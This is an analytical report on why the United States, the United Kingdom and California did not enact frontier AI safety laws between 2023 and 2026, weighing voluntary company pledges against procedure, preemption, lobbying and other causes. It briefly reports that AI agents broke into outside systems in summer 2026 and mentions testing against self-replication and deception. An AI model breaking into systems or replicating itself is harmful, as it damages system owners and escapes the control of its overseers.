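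AI bills may have failed simply because most technology bills fail. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. None became law, although the annual defence acts included some AI provisions.

Bills on privacy and online safety had far longer to build support than AI bills and did little better. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor failed in June 2024, when the committee's chair cancelled a vote at the last minute. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms protect minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but did not pass the House. It had 75 cosponsors when a committee approved it again in August 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.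 Since a bill with 91 Senate votes can fail, the failure of AI bills that never reached a vote needs no special explanation.

Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent and requires platforms to remove them. But the law was narrow, the First Lady campaigned for it, and several large platforms supported it.

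Voluntary commitments by companies may be part of the reason Congress has passed so few technology laws. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that a privacy law could wait because the industry was making progress on its own.

State legislatures have passed many more AI laws than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of these laws were probably narrow, so the comparison is rough. But state legislators had heard the same industry promises as members of Congress, which suggests that the main obstacle was in Congress.

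### Procedure and the calendar

A committee normally has to take up a bill before it can reach a vote. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. The draft was split into separate bills, eleven of which cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the floor, and Obernolte was calling the process "frustratingly slow".

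Committee leaders have also resisted giving up control of AI policy. In November the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles much of that work, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic leaders of House committees were lobbying against a similar panel in the House.

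Lack of legislative time explains why John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill failed. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold 2026), Kennedy said that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably afterwards too. He therefore asked for unanimous consent, which takes almost no floor time. Rand Paul blocked the bill even though it was mild and left companies in control of the switch.

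Procedure can explain why a popular bill fails, but not why leaders give it so little time, since they can find time when they want to. On 9 November, for example, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that included protections for electricity customers near data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Solender notes that large bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises, as the 2021 infrastructure act followed the pandemic. The summer's break-ins by AI agents alarmed many legislators, but House leaders did not treat them as such a crisis.

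### The fight over state law

Federal preemption has divided people who agree that AI needs rules. Suppose 75 of the 100 senators want a federal safety law. Twenty-five of them will vote for it only if it overrides state laws, 25 only if it does not, and 25 will accept either version. Each version gets 50 votes, ten short of the 60 it needs.

In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws for ten years without offering federal rules in return. They put the moratorium into that summer's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, then withdrew her support. She told Axios (2025) that Congress could not block state laws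 until it had passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, which it had so far failed to do. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The White House then tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. House Republican leaders gave up that December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard.

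On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the companies still needed Congress to override state laws.

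The June 2026 House draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would override state laws on how companies develop AI models. The override would last three years, and states could still regulate how people use the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

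Supporters of strict rules attacked the exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed any override of state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". These groups wanted binding regulation but judged that the draft would remove more protection than it added.

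In July Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The original version barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite after the election would not preempt stricter state laws.

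Trahan's change may win over Democrats, but it gives the industry less reason to support the bill, because a federal minimum would leave companies with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The dispute also crosses party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed even a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

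Preemption explains the absence of a federal AI law in 2025 and 2026 much better than in 2023, when there were few state AI laws to override. It also gives companies a reason to want a federal law, because a voluntary commitment might forestall a new federal rule but cannot exempt a company from a state law.

### The Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The Senate came closest to a bipartisan safety bill in talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Their draft grew out of a bill Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl's sources, reported that the three were close to proposing the draft in July 2026 when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic had endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, so its objection was not necessarily that the bill was too strict.

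Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a split over how far it should go. The negotiators had taken on most of the hard questions at once. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that they were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. They were also considering whether the government could go to court to block a release, and whether to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

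By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement, that his committee could not take up the bill until after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that". Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules, which gave Republicans little reason to make difficult concessions.

There is no public evidence that any negotiator in these talks called a provision unnecessary because companies were already doing what it required. Someone probably would have made that argument if voluntary commitments had held up the talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing even though Trump's June order already let them do so voluntarily, so she did not consider the voluntary scheme enough. Hawley took a similar view of his own bill with Blumenthal, telling Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing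 some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up".

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have spent heavily on influencing AI policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 3,410 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that total includes lobbying on many issues besides AI. For the 2026 elections, investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political committee, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports safety regulation.

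Executives also had unusual access to senators. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that this secrecy helped stall legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They are not neutral, since they had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. But the forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, contained little about guardrails.

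Lobbying may explain a great deal about the absence of a federal AI law, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. A company may need only a committee chair to block a bill, but it needs 60 senators, a House majority and a president to pass one. Money alone does not seem to decide the outcome, since companies failed to get the preemption they wanted in July 2025 and again that December.

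Lobbying is the hardest explanation to separate from voluntary commitments, because spending totals do not measure how often lobbyists cited those commitments in private.

### China and the change of president

Many Republicans oppose strict rules because they fear losing the AI race to China. On 15 September Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, cited competition with China in arguing for one standard to replace "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Fear of China can therefore lead legislators to oppose a safety law or to support a federal law that overrides the states.

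Competition with China has also led to support for binding rules. In November 2026 both Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions on chip exports to China to the defence bill. Johnson was willing to restrict what an American company sells when he thought it would strengthen the country against China. Competition explains opposition to laws that might slow American developers, but it is a weak reason to oppose a duty to report accidents. Thune told Reuters that Congress could set guardrails against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race.

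The change of president in January 2025 explains why Biden's reporting rules disappeared and why later bills faced a likely veto. It cannot explain why Congress passed nothing in 2023 and 2024, when the president was asking for legislation and Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans controlled the House in both years, so party control could account for what happened both before and after January 2025, but only in combination with existing disagreements.

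### Doubt about what to write

Some legislators say they do not know enough to write good rules, a reasonable worry when the technology changes faster than Congress works. A bad definition could burden harmless software, which was Rand Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill. Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle to a federal AI law, that obstacle should have shrunk as legislators learned more. Since 2023 the Senate has held its AI forums, a House task force has published its report, and Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, has helped write a detailed bill. Yet in September 2026 Paul proposed another study. Some of the bills would also have informed the government by requiring companies to report incidents and risks. Doubt that Congress understands AI is a good reason to hesitate over licensing, but a weaker reason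 to reject reporting requirements.

It is hard to judge whether these doubts are sincere. Paul has opposed federal regulation in many fields, so he might have objected to the kill switch however much he knew. Members less firmly opposed to regulation who are unsure what to require may find it easier to wait if company promises make it seem that the companies are acting.

### The next Congress

The election removed some obstacles to a federal AI law but left others. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. But the filibuster and the veto remain, and Democrats disagree on an approach, with proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a charter like the one banks need, according to the National Law Review. It expects attention to move quickly to the 2028 presidential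 race and considers a congressional override of state laws much less likely than before.

The veto may do more to shape the bill than to stop it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the veto as a reason for Congress to choose light regulation. A sponsor who needs Trump's signature has an incentive to propose something close to what he has already accepted, including the internal controls and audits in the September accord. The accord could then weaken a law by serving as the starting point for negotiations.

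Supporters of regulation have some reason for hope. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws were increasing the pressure on Congress. Meanwhile, House Democratic committee leaders, who want a law but cannot yet pass one, have asked five AI companies to commit voluntarily to reporting safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

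### How much is left for the pledges to explain

A federal AI law faced so many obstacles that removing one would probably not have been enough to pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing the Senate, then a 50 per cent chance of passing the House, then a 30 per cent chance of being signed by the president. Its overall chance is 6 per cent. If company pledges cut its chance in the Senate to 30 per cent, its overall chance falls to 4.5 per cent. If the House and the president were each 90 per cent likely to agree, the same pledges would cut the overall chance from about 32 per cent to 24. Pledges can therefore do much more harm to a bill that the House and the president are likely to support.

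The pledges most plausibly made a difference in mid-September 2026, when employees' warnings and the summer's incidents had put unusual pressure on Congress. On the day Johnson said that companies could police themselves, he also announced that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House. The planned meeting gave him something to offer other than a vote. But Johnson thought the warnings were overstated, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. The accord may have eased the pressure on Republican leaders, but nothing suggests that it determined whether a bill passed.

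The pledges' effect in the summer of 2023 is harder to judge, because they could have discouraged legislators from drafting a bill at all. But such a bill would have faced the same divided Congress that passed none of the other 150. Voluntary commitments therefore seem to have been a minor cause at most, and to have worked mainly by helping people who already opposed a law. Their influence could grow in the next Congress, where a bill would need fewer additional votes to pass.

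| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Congress rarely passes technology law | The failure of AI bills alongside privacy and online-safety bills | Why the record is so poor, and why the Take It Down Act passed |
| Procedure and the calendar | Popular bills that never reached a vote; the defeat of Kennedy's bill | Why leaders gave AI bills so little time |
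| Federal preemption | The opposition to the June 2026 draft, the rewriting of the FRONTIER Act and part of the Senate deadlock | 2023, when there were few state AI laws to override |
| Lobbying and campaign money | The ease of blocking bills and executives' access to senators | The industry's two defeats on preemption in 2025 |
| Competition with China | Republican opposition to rules that might slow developers | Resistance to light duties such as incident reporting |
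| Change of president | The end of Biden's reporting rules and the threat of a veto | The absence of a law in 2023 and 2024 |
| Doubt about what to write | Caution over broad definitions and calls for further study | Why three years of study changed so few positions |
| Voluntary commitments | An argument for leaders who already opposed a law, and perhaps some relief from pressure in September 2026 | The failure of bills on matters that no pledge covered, and Senate talks that stalled before the accord |

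## The United Kingdom's decision to wait

A filibuster or a veto can block an American AI bill, but a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it chooses. The absence of a British law on frontier AI therefore mostly reflects ministers' decisions. The Conservatives, in office until July 2024, argued openly for waiting. Labour promised a law and then kept postponing it.

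### The Conservative argument

Conservative ministers decided against an AI law before any company had signed the White House commitments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, almost four months before the commitments. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned that "rushing to legislate too early" could burden businesses. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, unless the arrangement worked well without one.

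Sunak (2023) gave another reason for waiting in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He did not argue that company promises were enough, and said the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", because they were the only people testing their models and were racing one another. His answer was a state body, the AI Safety Institute, to test the models itself.

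Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that researchers had already done much to explain how AI works and map its risks. His objection is stronger for familiar harms such as discrimination than for the weapons risks Sunak had described, since nobody could be sure what the next generation of models could do. But that uncertainty also supports some kinds of law, because a duty to test models and report the results would have given ministers the knowledge they lacked.

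Waiting to learn makes sense if the government then acts on what it learns. Suppose a law written today is equally likely to be good, and worth 200 to the public, or clumsy, and worth minus 50. Its average value is 75. If two years of study would guarantee the good version, but the delay loses a fifth of the benefit, the later law is worth 160. But in the meantime ministers may lose interest or lose office, as Sunak did a little over eight months after his speech. If the chance that they ever pass the later law is below 75/160, or about 47 per cent, the public does better with a law now.

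### Five conditions for a law

In February 2024 the government responded to feedback on its white paper. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". They also sketched binding duties for the few companies building the most capable general-purpose models. Officials would identify these models by the computing power used in training and by tests of risky capabilities. Ministers wrote that countries would want binding measures if AI kept improving exponentially and if "voluntary measures are deemed incommensurate to the risk", which they thought could happen.

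They set five conditions. The government would consider legislating only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was "not sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively by all relevant parties";
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that a law would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

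The condition on voluntary measures is the clearest British evidence for displacement, because it meant the government would not legislate if it trusted the companies to keep their promises. Taken literally, though, the condition was easy to meet, since one important developer's refusal to cooperate would satisfy it.

Ministers also doubted the companies. They wrote that competition to release more capable systems might pull companies away from the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to manage if more firms built such systems. They conceded that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the developers of the most powerful models. By their own account, two of the five conditions were already close to being met. But they were not yet confident that they knew which measures would work, and this uncertainty seems to have held them back more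 than faith in company promises.

### A tester that needs permission

The AI Safety Institute was meant to remedy that ignorance. DSIT said it would study what the most advanced systems could do but was "not a regulator". If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with existing regulators. Leading companies had pledged to give it priority access to their systems. Labour renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 without giving it legal powers over developers.

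The government's own testing therefore depended on a company promise. Ministers were delaying legislation because they did not know enough, and the institute could learn only from what companies let it examine. A company that withheld its models would have prolonged the ignorance that was the main reason for having no law. But a refusal would also have been the most obvious sign that voluntary measures were failing, so any company that wanted to avoid a law had a good reason to cooperate.

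Companies' cooperation with the institute started slowly but later improved. Politico reported in April 2024 that some leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. In December 2025 the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

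That September the institute lost some of its access to new models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from the institute until the American government had tested them, according to unnamed sources quoted by Politico and summarised in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Testing had resumed by 12 October, when the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

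A British law would have strengthened the institute's position without giving it complete control. Parliament can ban a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but if the American government objects to the test, the company may leave the British market.

### What held the Conservatives back

The Conservatives' stated reasons for waiting changed in less than a year. They first cited the burden on business, then a lack of knowledge, and then a list of reasons that included confidence in voluntary measures. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, when asked about mandatory rules, the department pointed to the companies' new commitments. Those commitments became a justification for continuing a policy that ministers had adopted for other reasons.

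There was probably no live bill for the promises to displace. The Financial Times reported in April 2024 that officials had begun drafting legislation on the most powerful models, but Sunak called an election on 22 May, the day after the Seoul summit opened. A private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, which would have created an AI authority, had passed the Lords that month without government backing, but it fell when Parliament dissolved.

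Public demand for rules rose. In surveys for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 62 per cent of people said in 2022–23 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In 2024–25, after the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 72 per cent said so. The companies' promises may have slowed that rise, but they did not satisfy the public.

The Conservatives are best compared with Labour, whose leaders heard the same promises. Those promises did not stop Labour, which wanted a law, from proposing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto, published on 13 June 2024, three weeks after the Seoul summit.

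### Labour's missing bill

Labour won a majority of more than 170 in July. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. Nine days later the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, launched work on a plan for AI and growth. He described the technology's benefits as opportunities the country "cannot afford to miss", according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024).

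Kyle still intended to legislate. In November he told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come within the next year. It would write the companies' existing voluntary agreements into law and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported the first long postponement of the bill. Labour sources said ministers had planned to publish it before Christmas but now did not expect it before the summer. Ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Earlier that month Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

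The second postponement came in June 2025, when the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would take at least another year. The original short bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Copyright was far more contentious, and the Lords had spent months resisting the government's data bill to get more protection for writers and musicians whose work AI companies use for training. Combining the two subjects tied a narrow safety duty to a dispute between two large industries. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, noted that the "comprehensive" bill might not arrive until mid-2026, and that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

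The bill had not appeared by the middle of 2026. When a member of the Lords asked about AI legislation that July, the minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation and growth and the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers had been giving similar answers for a year. In July 2025, when asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). But a regulator that can check how a hospital uses a model may have no say over how an American company trained it.

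In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government had "empowered" the institute to carry out "onerous testing" of frontier models against clear red lines, including self-replication and deception (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a company would have broken no law by releasing a model that crossed one of these lines.

### The autumn of 2026

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, gave Narayan the AI brief and a seat at the cabinet table. Parliament soon pressed him on the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or the government was considering statutory requirements. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to what she called a global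 lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser, had written the growth plan. His appointment came too late to explain the postponements of 2025, but it helps explain her concern about the companies' influence.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, one of which happened at the AI Security Institute. He listed new money for biosecurity and incident response, guidance on running AI agents, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to manage cyber threats. His list included no bill on frontier AI, and he did not cite the companies' promises as a reason to do without one.

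A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, peers were also complaining that Starmer's promised legislation had never appeared. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but such bills rarely pass without government support. A government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) conceded only that nobody should assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient".

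At the Labour conference, Narayan gave a new reason to wait. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers said that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also does not address the main danger, because British hospitals and banks mostly use foreign models.

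Narayan (2026) sounded more willing to legislate in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressing that laws need institutions behind them. He cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created after earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little. The comparison supports the institute's critics as much as its defenders, since the Factory Act gave the first four inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. He also told companies that could not control a model's risks, "do not release the system". The Seoul signatories had already promised this, and he had no power to make them do it.

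Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her criticism may have quickly become outdated. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported on 24 October that the government had tabled a clause for the cyber bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the AI Security Institute's voluntary access could gain legal backing without a separate AI bill. The clause's effect will depend on which companies it covers and whether officials can act on bad test results.

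Burnham was still speaking cautiously at the end of November. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he acknowledged the current approach might not always be enough and planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss AI.

### Why Labour waited

Labour had a proposal with a realistic chance of becoming law, which the Conservatives barely had and American sponsors seldom had. It also had a manifesto promise, a large majority and a minister describing the bill's contents. If Starmer had introduced the short bill in late 2024, it would very probably have passed, but its prospects fell sharply between November 2024 and February 2025.

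The main political change in those months was Trump's return to office, which the Guardian's sources named as a reason for the delay. Several companies also published safety frameworks just before the Paris summit in February, as they had promised at Seoul, so the timing alone is also consistent with displacement. But nobody is known to have cited the frameworks as a reason for the delay, and Kyle had wanted to make the existing agreements binding even though he thought they were working. The stated reasons, which include relations with Washington, investment and copyright, explain the delay better than the companies' promises do.

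A lack of public demand cannot explain the retreat, since support for rules had risen. A general reluctance to legislate cannot explain it either, because Labour banned using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent and moved to criminalise models optimised for producing child abuse material. Those laws punished conduct that almost nobody defends, whereas a testing law would have put duties on the main business of American companies from which ministers were seeking investment.

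The promises probably mattered because they made delay easier to defend. A minister could point to the institute's tests of more than 30 models as an outside check on frontier developers. Without the access that allowed those tests, postponing the bill would have looked much worse. On this view, the motive for waiting came from Washington and the Treasury rather than from the promises themselves.

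The events of autumn 2026 partly test that explanation. If voluntary access had helped ministers put off a law, losing it should have made them more willing to legislate. The access faltered in September, and the clause on inspecting AI companies followed in October. This sequence fits the explanation, but AI agents had also broken into outside systems that summer, which could have prompted the clause even if the institute had never lost access to a model.

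## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, in August 2024 by about three votes to one in each chamber, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It had come closer to becoming law than any earlier American bill on the subject, so voluntary company commitments had more potential regulation to displace in California than in Washington.

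### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that another developer had spent more than $10 million training further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the intended targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

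The bill would have required a developer, before training such a model, to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and guard against them. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, follow the protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* notes that it would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

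If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to Fortune (2024), the August amendments replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and removed a proposed new regulator. The amended bill still included a Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency.

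### What the opponents wrote

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The company mentioned voluntary commitments twice, first as one of several signs that the federal government was already acting, and then as a framework that had reinforced its existing practices. It wrongly described the commitments as part of Biden's executive order, which came later.

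OpenAI offered little federal law as an alternative to SB 1047. It named three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed the US AI Safety Institute (a federal body that tested models and wrote guidance), widened researchers' access to computing, and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have imposed a safety duty on developers. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision" of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

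A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce relied more heavily on the pledges. In a letter of 6 September that CCIA (2024) published, the coalition asked Newsom to veto the bill and told him that many of its members had supported the White House commitments. It said it would support "something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. Of all the opponents' arguments, this comes closest to displacement, because the coalition offered the governor a gentler alternative to a bill he was about to receive.

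Meta's objections to the bill focused on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected to "standards that don't exist" and to unrealistic duties on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, Local News Matters reported. Neither company is reported to have cited its voluntary commitments, though both had signed the White House and Seoul pledges. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

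The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, listed seven objections to the bill in a letter to Wiener. They included the cost to start-ups, criminal penalties, vagueness, the shutdown duty and a bias towards closed models. None concerned voluntary commitments. The firm argued that the bill was unnecessary because criminal law already forbids making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. It also thought the bill interfered unconstitutionally with commerce between states.

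Its criticism of the thresholds was partly mistaken. It cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that lower threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. It had better grounds for expecting the bill to cover more developers over time. At the growth rate it quoted, a factor of 4.1 per year, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the 10²⁶ threshold in about six months.

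Members of Congress from Newsom's own party made a veto politically easier for him. In a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, that developers would stop releasing open models, and that companies might leave the state. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom for a veto, which they called a "somewhat unusual" step, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that states should defer to Congress on the subject. Neither of Lofgren's letters mentions a company's promises.

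Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico had suggested a different motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. KQED reported that she denied this motive.

| Opponent | Voluntary commitments | Harm to open source | Cost or lost business | Federal primacy |
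|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, twice | Only as a trade-off for federal officials | Yes | Yes, the main argument |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | None reported | Yes, the main argument | Yes | None reported |
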